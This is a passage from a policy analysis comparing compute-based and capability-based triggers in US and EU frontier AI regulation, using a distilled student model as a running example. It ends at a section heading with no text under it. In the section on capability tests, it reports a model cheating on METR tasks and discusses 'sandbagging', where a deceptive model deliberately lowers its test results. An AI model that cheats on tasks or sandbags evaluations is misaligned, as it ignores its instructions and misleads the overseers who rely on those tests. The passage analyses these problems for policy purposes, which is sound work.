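A summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and "any subsequent substantial modification". A frontier developer is any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or started training such a model. As in California, the compute count for a student model with its own training run would probably start from zero.

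A developer's duties then depend on its size. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliates. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the commentator amuseonx, gives the figures for a "very large" developer as $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would publish a risk framework and have an auditor check each year that they follow it. Very large ones would also hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. The standard for that judgement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

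Saxena writes that the bill sets duties according to what a system can do, but its definitions depend on compute, revenue and spending. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would fall outside them even if it were excellent at hacking.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The changes they list concern state laws, incident reports and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and don't include a new cutoff. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, it lapses and a member would have to reintroduce it.

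Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report incidents and let outside evaluators review their work. The bill treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and would revise parts of it. In early November, Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft.

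Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it that month (Common Dreams, 2026), as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Sanders's office says in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the legislation would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. The pause reportedly applies to training above 10^25 operations.

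The ban itself depends on capability. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A distilled model that met this definition would be illegal no matter how little compute its training used, though one with 8 billion parameters is very unlikely to meet it.

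If the pause does start at 10^25, it would not cover most distillation. A laboratory that couldn't train a larger model could still use its existing teacher models to train better students below the threshold. It would also have a stronger reason to do so than under the other proposals, because a halt to training restricts a developer far more than a duty to publish reports.

| Proposal | Which models | Which companies | Status in early December 2026 |
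|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties for large frontier developers | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | More than 10^26, including substantial modifications | Extra duties in two tiers, by revenue and AI spending | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Reportedly more than 10^25 | Disputed | Private draft, under revision |
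| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | Ban: superintelligent systems. Pause: reportedly more than 10^25 | Ban: any person or entity | Introduced in September |

### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks, who has since left his post as Trump's AI adviser, objects that Anthropic's cutoff is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for today's leading models. He argues that compliance costs would hurt small firms most and so favour well-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he had written that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

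His figure for the leading models is plausible, since one year of growth from Grok-3 at Epoch AI's median rate would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10^27 operations. Many start-ups could also afford a run of 10^25 operations, which costs roughly $7 million. If compute were the only condition, the draft could apply to companies far from the frontier.

But the policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 had a second condition. As The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it, the rules would apply to a developer only if:

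C > 10^25 and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

Here C is the training compute of a company's model, R is the company's yearly revenue from AI, and S is its yearly spending on AI research. A start-up that spends $7 million on a training run and earns $20 million a year meets the compute threshold but not the revenue or research spending thresholds, so it has no duties. Sacks's objection about start-ups therefore mostly fails under this rule.

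It is less clear whether the draft bill kept the second condition. Baker Botts attributes the condition to the June framework but mentions only "covered developers" when discussing the bill. Cimino said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a complaint from Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, that the draft closely matched the framework. Both remarks suggest that the condition survived.

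The revenue test probably survived in some form, though these descriptions don't settle it. Sacks's description suggests that it didn't, but he gives the definition of a frontier model. A bill can define the model by compute alone and put the revenue test in its definition of the developer, as SB 53 does for large developers. His word "eventually" would also fit a bill with a revenue test that more companies meet as they grow.

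If the company-size test were dropped, the lower cutoff would cause trouble for companies that build on open-weight models. Baker Botts says the draft borrows language from California's laws. If it also borrows their counting rule, the compute used to train the original model counts toward any modified version. A company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B for its customers would then have a model above the 10^25 cutoff from the first training step, even though the fine-tuning might cost only a few thousand dollars. Far fewer open-weight models could cause this problem if the cutoff were 10^26.

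Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about the cutoff's purpose. Sacks compares it with the best current models, so to him a fixed cutoff looks more outdated every year. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it wants to review its criteria at least annually and eventually replace compute with capability. Current estimates of efficiency gains imply that a capability that took 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order would have taken well under 10^25 three years later, so by that measure Anthropic's cutoff is already too high. Lawmakers should therefore raise the cutoff if they want to single out the leading models, but lower it, probably by more than Anthropic proposes, if they want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

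The draft may also give agencies no way to update the cutoff. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, whom thezvi quotes, says the draft gives agencies almost no power to make rules, while the FRONTIER Act gives them a great deal. Without that power, only Congress could change the cutoff.

### What a tenfold lower cutoff would add

Lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 makes no difference for the student model in the running example. Its training compute is below both cutoffs unless the law also counts the teacher's training, which would put it above both.

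The training formula shows which models the change does affect. A model with N active parameters reaches 10^25 operations after 10^25 / 6N training tokens:

| Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^25 | Tokens needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (the example student) | 208 trillion | 2,080 trillion |
| 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| 49 billion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
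| 104 billion (Kimi K3) | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

Developers have trained recent models on up to about 36 trillion tokens. A model trained on that much text needs about 46 billion active parameters to pass the lower cutoff and 460 billion to pass the higher one. Lowering the cutoff would therefore add large models that are some way behind the leaders. Of the models discussed earlier, it would add GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, and probably GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K3.

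Covering large open-weight models could indirectly help regulators address distillation. Anyone can use a model like Kimi K3 as a teacher, so if it had to be tested for dangerous abilities, regulators would know something about what its students might learn. But even K3 would be covered only if Moonshot AI met the revenue or spending condition.

The cutoff would have to be below 4.8 × 10^23 operations to cover the example student by its own training compute. A training run of that size costs about a third of a million dollars. A cutoff that low would also cover DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and hundreds of ordinary models. A company-size condition could exempt most of their developers, but it would also exempt a small company that made a dangerous student.

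### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that a law should cover the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI instead of starting from the model. They point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because financial products change too fast for product-by-product rules.

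They have two main objections to rules based on models. First, a powerful system now often combines several models with other software, so its abilities and risks depend partly on that software and on how much computing power it uses to run. Second, criteria based on a model's properties, such as training compute, may soon be out of date, and even a regulator with the power to update them may struggle to do so well. They don't want company-based rules to replace every other kind of AI law.

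Ball later turned the idea into a bill in *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The bill would require developers whose yearly AI research spending exceeds a certain level to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. A separate rule would require developers of language models with many monthly active users to publish how they intend the models to behave.

A spending threshold has an advantage over a training-compute threshold in dealing with distillation. A company's research budget includes the cost of training the teacher model, generating text with it, running failed experiments and paying the staff who found a more efficient method. A compute rule has to specify whether each of these counts, while a spending rule includes them all, whichever model they were for. But a spending rule doesn't include what other companies spent. A start-up that buys answers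 from another company's teacher pays only for those answers, which may cost very little compared with training the teacher.

The table applies three rules to four invented companies. The first column of answers uses the FRONTIER Act's cutoff, the second uses Anthropic's June framework, and the third uses a rule that covers companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Company | 10^26 cutoff | 10^25 cutoff plus revenue or spending | Spending alone |
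|---|---|---|---|
| A spends $2 billion a year, trains the example teacher and sells only the student | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B spends $2 billion a year but trains only efficient models below 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| C, a start-up, trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| D, a start-up, distils the example student from A's teacher | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

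Company B is the clearest gain from the spending rule. For company A, the result depends on which of its models the duties apply to. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess only its frontier models, so the student would be left out even though A is covered. If A had to assess the catastrophic risk of every model it released, the student would be included, and nobody would need to decide whether distillation had produced a new model or a version of the old one. That rule would also apply to harmless models, such as one that only transcribes speech, unless the law let A dismiss them after a brief check.

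Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach has difficulty with Company D. D's student model can do the same damage as the one A sells, but D may have ten employees and no revenue. A company-based rule deliberately exempts such small firms to spare them the cost of compliance. The approach works best if dangerous abilities always appear first in large companies, which can then warn everyone else before cheap copies spread.

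People who prefer model-based rules would naturally make the same reply, since a model's ability to help with an attack doesn't depend on its developer's finances. Heim and Koessler's argument for compute as a first filter applies to anyone who trains at a given scale, including a company with no sales. To fix an outdated cutoff, the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation define the covered models by capabilities relevant to the risks, and update that definition regularly. Representative Josh Gottheimer is pressing for mandatory government review of the most advanced models, according to amuseonx. None of these positions resolves the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, that updating a definition is hard, and a capability-based definition would need updating as the tests became less useful.

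A law can also combine the two approaches, but its reach depends on how it joins them. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers both require a model above the compute cutoff *and* a company above a certain size, so each condition narrows the law. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends this as a focus on the "handful of companies" at the top, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A law that applied to developers with a model above 10^25 *or* spending above $1 billion would add companies B and C. Only a capability trigger or a rule about its teacher could cover D.

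### Amodei's proposal of 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a newer plan with five principles in an essay on 30 November 2026. The principles would apply to companies developing AI at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei rejected the charge that Anthropic wants to burden small companies, writing that the regulation it has supported applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes this line and reprints a reply, apparently from Sacks, that points to the 10^25 definition in the draft bill.

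The essay relies less on compute than the draft does. According to HotAir's summary, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. A government agency would decide which safety and security measures a model needs at each level of capability, and could block the training or use of a model that lacked them. An efficient model could reach such a threshold as easily as a large one, but the rules would apply only if its developer counted as near the frontier. Amodei would also require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, which would cover a teacher model that the company never sells.

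Another of his principles would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. This could delay some distillation, since training on a teacher model's answers is one way to improve another model. But a small student model may not count as a future frontier model, in which case the company could start distilling at once.

Amodei mentions distillation in a different context, his proposals on China. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists stricter measures against it there, next to blocking chip exports and protecting model parameters. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had similarly said in June that developers should have channels for reporting distillation attacks to a government agency. Both treat distillation as a way of stealing from the teacher model's developer.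 Better protection might reduce the number of unauthorised student models, but it would not affect those that a company makes from its own teacher or from an open-weight one.

The essay is an outline, and Bullock doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. He wrote on the day the essay appeared that the company had supported only one federal bill, its own draft, which did little of what Amodei now recommends.

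The essay and the draft also differ on whether states could cover small models. Amodei writes that a federal law should be "primarily a floor", in a passage quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Trahan's reworked bill would reportedly override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Under either approach, New York could probably bring back its clause on distilled models. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, and Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. If Congress passed either draft with a compute cutoff, states would have much less room to cover distilled models below the cutoff.

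## Compute and capability triggers compared

Most of the rules would leave out the student model in the running example, whether Congress or the states write them. The student has 8 billion parameters, and its own training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or about 2.5 × 10^24 including those its teacher used to generate text for it. The table assumes that the company that made the student has no larger model of its own.

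| Rule | What starts the duties | What it counts or tests | When the developer knows | Who can check | The example student | Who updates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological models | The model's own training | Before training | Commerce Department, from company reports | Not covered | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act, compute presumption | More than 10^25 operations | Training and private synthetic data | Before training | AI Office, from documents and its own tests | Not covered | Commission, by delegated act |
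| EU AI Act, capability route | Matching the most advanced models, or a Commission decision | Capabilities and impact | After tests, or when the Commission tells it | AI Office and scientific panel | Covered only if it matches the leaders or the Commission designates it | The standard rises with the best models |
| California, Illinois and amended New York laws | More than 10^26 operations | Original training and later modifications | Before training | The state; auditors in Illinois | Not covered | The legislature |
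| New York's clause on distilled models (repealed) | A frontier teacher, similar capabilities and a cost above $5 million | The teacher's status, the final run's cost and similarity | Cost before training, similarity afterwards | The state, if it can identify the teacher | Not covered, because it cost too little | The legislature |
| 2026 US order | No binding duties; the NSA can label a model | Hacking ability, in a classified test | After the government's test | Federal agencies only | Could qualify if closed and good enough at hacking | Federal agencies |
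| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties by company size | Original training and substantial modifications | Before training | Auditors, for larger companies | Not covered | Congress and, through rules, agencies |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Reportedly more than 10^25 operations, perhaps with a company-size test | Training compute | Before training | Outside evaluators | Not covered | Probably Congress |

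A developer can know before training whether the rules based on compute alone will apply, but none of those rules covers the student model. Only the EU's capability route and the 2026 order could cover it, and both depend on tests of a finished model.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should base heavier duties on better measures. Training compute is easy to calculate but only loosely related to danger, so it can justify light duties such as notifying the government and testing the model. An order to change a model or keep it off the market needs better evidence. Training compute could also trigger some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, as long as the developer could drop them if tests showed that the model wasn't dangerous.

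Regulators in other fields use filters similar to compute thresholds. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and looks more closely only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Both thresholds identify cases worth examining more closely, although they don't measure harm.

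*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues for the Institute for Law & AI, makes much the same case. Heim is an author of both papers, so they are not independent opinions. The second paper stresses that an operation count is a single number that people can compare across hardware, unlike the quality of training data or algorithms. Capability results arrive only after the developer has paid for training, and two competent testers may disagree about them.

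*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute as a way to identify which models to examine, and capability and risk estimates as a way to help regulators and developers decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

On this view, most small models should be exempt. Only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time Pistillo and colleagues wrote. They thought small general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks, so a lower cutoff would burden developers and regulators for little benefit, though they accepted that this could change. Heim and Koessler add that other laws still apply to exempt models, including criminal law, liability for harm and rules on particular uses such as hiring. Those laws mostly apply after someone has used the model or caused harm, which may be too late to prevent a pandemic.

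The Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after the veto of California's SB 1047, argues that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It concludes that regulators should test every model trained with more compute than the previous generation, and raise the threshold if they find no dangerous abilities.

That is a good plan for spotting a danger when it first appears, but it offers little guidance for when smaller models catch up, a question the article explicitly leaves aside. The question is no longer hypothetical for hacking, since Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws in April 2026. If efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, an ability that first took the example teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations would take only the student's 4.8 × 10^23 after about 3.6 to 5.9 years. Distillation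 could make the wait much shorter. A compute filter gives society that much warning, but a fixed cutoff offers no further protection once smaller models have the ability.

Both papers suggest setting the cutoff lower than current models seem to require, because developers keep finding ways to improve a model after pre-training. Heim and Koessler estimate that such methods can match the gain from 5 to 20 times more training compute, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate up to 30 times. Dividing the European cutoff by 20 gives 5 × 10^23, which is just above the student's training compute and would leave the student out. Dividing it by 30 gives 3.3 × 10^23, which would cover the student. Pistillo and colleagues also say that open-weight models may need a lower cutoff for some duties, since other people can train them further and nobody can recall them.

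### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. Hooker (2024) calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*.

Her first argument is that small models are improving too fast for size to indicate danger. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

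However, training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Meta's model took 7.2 × 10^23 operations and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, or about five times as many. The example still supports Hooker, but less strongly than it would if compute differed as much as the parameter counts. Her evidence also consists of benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training on the questions.

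Hooker's second argument is that scaling laws predict particular abilities poorly. Many published scaling laws rest on fewer than 100 models. Some abilities, such as writing code, improve fairly predictably, but nobody has shown that a particular danger begins near 10^25 or 10^26 operations. She concludes that lawmakers chose these numbers without scientific support.

Heim and Koessler accept that the right cutoff is uncertain but reply that Hooker overlooks what a cutoff is for. If crossing it leads only to reports and tests, the developer of a harmless model above the cutoff loses some time and money. This reply doesn't address dangerous models below the cutoff, which never trigger those tests.

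They also expect improvements after pre-training to help large models at least as much as small ones, so a small model should rarely outperform several generations of larger ones. DeepSeek's distilled models partly support this. The 32-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o, which probably took about ten times as much compute, but it trailed R1, the newer reasoning model it was distilled from. Compute may therefore rank models fairly well within a generation but badly across generations, and a fixed legal cutoff has to work across them.

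Hooker's third criticism is of the rules for counting compute. Many products pass a request through several models in turn or combine their answers. Each model's training compute can be below a cutoff even if the total is above it, and most laws don't say whether to add the amounts together. Pistillo and colleagues describe combining models in this way as a possible means of evading the rules.

Heim and Koessler would simplify the count by including only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% for the language models they knew of, so leaving it out made little difference in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1%, but Epoch AI's figures show reasoning training growing much faster. Counting only pre-training would now miss more compute. The EU's broader count better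 matches how developers build models but makes record-keeping harder.

Hooker also points out that two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. That is probably an advantage when deciding which models to test. Anyone can cheaply remove safety training from an open-weight model, so regulators need to know what the model could do without it. A more serious problem is that models serving many languages need more compute to do equally well in each one. A cutoff could therefore burden a multilingual model that is no more dangerous than an English one. The EU lets developers contest the presumption, which helps in such cases. American laws without that option would be harsher.

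### Adjusting the count for better methods

Lawmakers could try to keep compute as the measure but correct it for progress. Effective compute is the amount of training a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of a reference year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a model trained t years after the reference year with C operations has an effective compute of:

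C_eff = C × r^t

Suppose the reference year is 2023 and a developer trains the example student in 2026. With r = 3, the student's 4.8 × 10^23 operations become 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the European cutoff. With r = 6, they become just over 10^26, which is also above the American cutoff. In both cases, the correction would cover the student without counting its teacher's compute.

The result depends heavily on r, and researchers don't agree on its value. A single average would also treat a careless developer as if it had used the best methods available. Regulators could instead measure each model's efficiency, but that would require testing its performance, so effective compute would become a capability test expressed in operations. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet. They think it suits companies better, since a company knows its own methods and can use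 the figure to decide when to run its next round of safety tests.

### Who can check the count?

A compute threshold is easy to apply for a developer that keeps good records and wants to comply, but harder for everyone else. Outsiders could estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 because their developers published the number of active parameters and training tokens. Developers of closed models rarely publish either figure, and reliable outside estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 seem to be lacking. Estimates based on test scores are too rough to determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

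Cloud companies can help measure compute because they already record chip-hours for billing. If a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for five weeks and gets 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European cutoff. But the bill doesn't show whether the customer trained one model, trained several or answered users' questions. Under the EU's counting rule, it would also matter whether the chips generated private synthetic data or text that the customer later published. If a company owns its data centres, there are no outside supplier's records to check.

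Billing records would be even less useful at the student's scale. Its training would take about 1,000 of these chips for two weeks, an order that would not stand out at a large cloud company. A developer could also split the work between suppliers. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals to catch such splitting by monitoring computing below the legal cutoff, and to build chips that can verify how much computing they have done.

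Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about its size. That is plausible for the largest training runs, but less reassuring at 10^25 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimate would cost about $7 million. It is hardly relevant to a student model that costs a third of a million dollars.

The industry had no standard for measuring training compute when Pistillo and colleagues wrote. The EU's guidelines now provide one, and such a standard is easier to write than one for capability. Most disputes would therefore be about models close to the threshold or about what the counting rule means. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy guide based on Hooker's essay, recommends clearer counting rules and alternatives to fixed cutoffs.

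### How reliable are capability tests?

A capability trigger avoids the counting problem, but it needs a test score that different people can reproduce. Recent results for the strongest models show that this is hard to achieve.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol could depend on how the tester scored cheating.

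A law using this measure would have to fix the scoring rule in advance, and the best rule depends on which danger the law addresses. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, but it may show that the model can find weaknesses in a computer system and will ignore its instructions, which matters a great deal for hacking or loss of control. A regulator might therefore need to record cheating separately.

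METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 270-hour figure is a poor measurement however one treats cheating. This problem affects the strongest models most. Small models that trail them are more likely to fall in the range where METR has enough suitable tasks. A fixed cutoff in that range could therefore work better for small models than for the strongest ones, provided the scoring rule was clear.

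The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. For example, a model might solve 65% of a set of puzzles with a tester's standard software and 95% with software its developer built for managing long tasks. An 80% cutoff would include the model only if it were tested with the developer's software.

Testing every model with the same software makes comparisons between developers fair. For a safety rule, the higher score a model gets with better software is probably more relevant, because it is closer to what a determined user could get from the model. But that score depends on how much work someone has put into the software. A start-up's student model tested with basic software might look harmless until its users build something better. Regulators would therefore need to set a minimum level of effort for the tests and repeat them when much better tools appear.

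Faulty questions are a third source of error. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had widely used to compare models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved all 500 correctly could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores.

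If a law had set its cutoff at a test score of 85%, a capable model could have stayed below it because some questions were flawed, while a weaker one could have crossed it with memorized answers. A regulator can replace a flawed test, but the new test may cover models that were exempt under the old one, even though the models haven't changed. The law would need to specify whether their developers then had new duties.

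Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Heim and Koessler discuss "sandbagging", in which a developer or a deceptive model deliberately lowers the test results. A low score on a dangerous task would then be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability. Regulators could make tests look more like ordinary use, or fine-tune the model to bring out what it can do. Fine-tuning requires deeper access than a public chat service provides, so the developer of a closed model would have to cooperate.

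Even an honest model that fails every attempt hasn't proved that it can't succeed. If it fails n independent attempts, the highest success rate still consistent with that result at the usual 95% level is about:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts might succeed about 30 times. This matters especially for small models because each attempt takes so little compute. The example student model can make 125 attempts with the compute its teacher uses for one. Testers would need to make as many attempts as a real attacker could, at least for tasks where the attacker can tell which attempt worked.

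*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute as the main threshold because no set of tests can cover every risk of an advanced model. This objection to capability tests is strongest for unknown dangers and weaker for known ones, since a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is more informative about that danger than any operation count. A compute threshold picks out models that might have unknown dangers, but it doesn't identify those dangers either.

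### What testing every small model would cost

Transformer objects to replacing compute triggers with capability triggers mainly because developers would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities. It predicts that this would lead to thousands of needless tests and that many start-ups would close.

Suppose a thorough set of expert tests costs $500,000. Testing the roughly 300 models above 10^23 operations that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2025 would cost about $150 million. The tests would cost more than training the example student, which comes to about $340,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, and more than 150 times as much as distilling DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student.

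A capability trigger would also need more than one test. As the Center for Data Innovation notes, the EU's code of practice narrows systemic risk to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testing each area requires different tasks, and some areas require experts with access to sensitive information.

Testing in two stages would reduce the cost. If an automated test cost $10,000 a model and flagged one model in ten for the full set, testing 300 models would cost $3 million for the automated tests plus $15 million for the full set on 30 models, or $18 million in total. For comparison, the Federation of American Scientists' memo estimated $30–75 million for the first year of independent testing under the 2026 order. The assumed prices could easily be wrong, but two-stage testing would save money across a wide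 range of prices because only the flagged models would get the expensive tests.

The cheap test then becomes the weak point, because a dangerous model that passes it gets no further attention. The number of models could also be far larger than 300. People constantly modify open-weight models, and treating every modified version as new would overwhelm even an automated system. It would be more manageable to test each base model with some allowance for fine-tuning, then test a modified version only if the change was substantial. But it is hard to judge by compute whether a change was substantial, since a tiny amount of training greatly changed the abilities of DeepSeek's student models.

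### A compute filter followed by tests

Heim and Koessler recommend the first combined design. A model above a compute cutoff gets tested, and the results determine any stricter duties. The developer pays for the tests, which is reasonable if the cutoff is high enough that only rich companies cross it. With a cutoff of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, the design reduces the burden on developers of large harmless models but does not cover the student.

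A much lower filter would cover more models. At 3 × 10^23 operations, the student model would have to undergo the automated test but would face heavier duties only if it did badly. This fits the principle that a crude measure should carry a light duty. The filter would still miss small specialised models, and it would depend on developers counting operations honestly. Small developers would need free or subsidised testing, or the filter would impose the costs that Heim and Koessler want to avoid.

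Transformer also suggests requiring tests for models whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the cutoff, though the article calls this "a bit of a fudge". Someone has to measure a model before knowing whether it is similar. Ordinary public benchmarks could serve for that first comparison, since most developers already run them to advertise their models. A closed student with published scores close to a frontier model's would then have to take the dangerous-capability tests. A developer could avoid this by publishing no scores, unless the law required a few standard ones for every model above a low compute cutoff.

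### Designation below the cutoff

The EU instead lets officials designate individual models below the compute threshold. This spares most small developers any testing. The public pays for identifying the models, and the developer of a designated model then pays for its own compliance.

Regulators could make the search less work by checking leaderboards and popular downloads, as Epoch AI does. They would probably have found the larger models distilled from R1 within days of their release this way, but they would miss a model whose only remarkable ability was in a field that public leaderboards don't cover.

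Designation also tends to come too late for open-weight models. Officials might act sooner if the developer of a frontier model had to report the capabilities of its own distilled versions before releasing them, but this duty would not cover unrelated developers. Designation works best as a backup for mistakes in the main rule. It will work poorly if capable models below the compute threshold become the norm.

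### Measuring against the best models

Some proposals avoid a fixed compute cutoff. One sets the cutoff at a tenth of the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Regulators could plan around such a steady number. But if the largest run reached 2 × 10^27 operations, the cutoff would rise to 2 × 10^26, even further above the student model.

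Hooker proposes ranking each year's models by an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for risks that concern governments, and examining the top 5 to 10%. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with it. Models could also be ranked within groups, for example biological models against one another. An efficient student model could rank highly on such an index despite its low compute.

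A rule covering the top 5 to 10 percent of models by score would cover that share regardless of how many models were dangerous. If developers released 1,000 models in a year, officials would examine 50 to 100 of them, whether five were dangerous or 500. Ranking the models would also require data on all 1,000, which would place some burden on every developer. A developer would not know its model's rank until competitors had released theirs, though officials could give more notice by using the previous year's scores to set the cutoff.

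A relative capability test, like the EU's, has a problem with timing. Suppose the leading score rises by g points a month, a student reaches the old leading score L months late, and the law covers models within m points of the leader. The law covers the student only if:

g × L ≤ m

If the law covers only models within five points of the leading score, and that score rises one point a month, a student model that matches today's leader a year from now will be 12 points behind and fall outside the law. It will be able to do everything the leading model could do when that model was new and its developer had heavy duties. A fixed standard would still cover the student, but it would also cover more models every year.

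The choice between a relative and a fixed standard depends on whether a capability stays dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that society may adapt, so the same capability can become less risky over time. This is plausible for some hacking, because a model has fewer flaws to exploit once companies have repaired the ones it can find. It is less plausible for biological weapons, where better defences can take many years. A relative standard may therefore suit general oversight of the leading companies, while a fixed one suits dangers against which defences improve slowly. Officials could relax the fixed standard when they had evidence of better defences, rather than whenever a stronger model appeared.

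### Reporting a developer's own results

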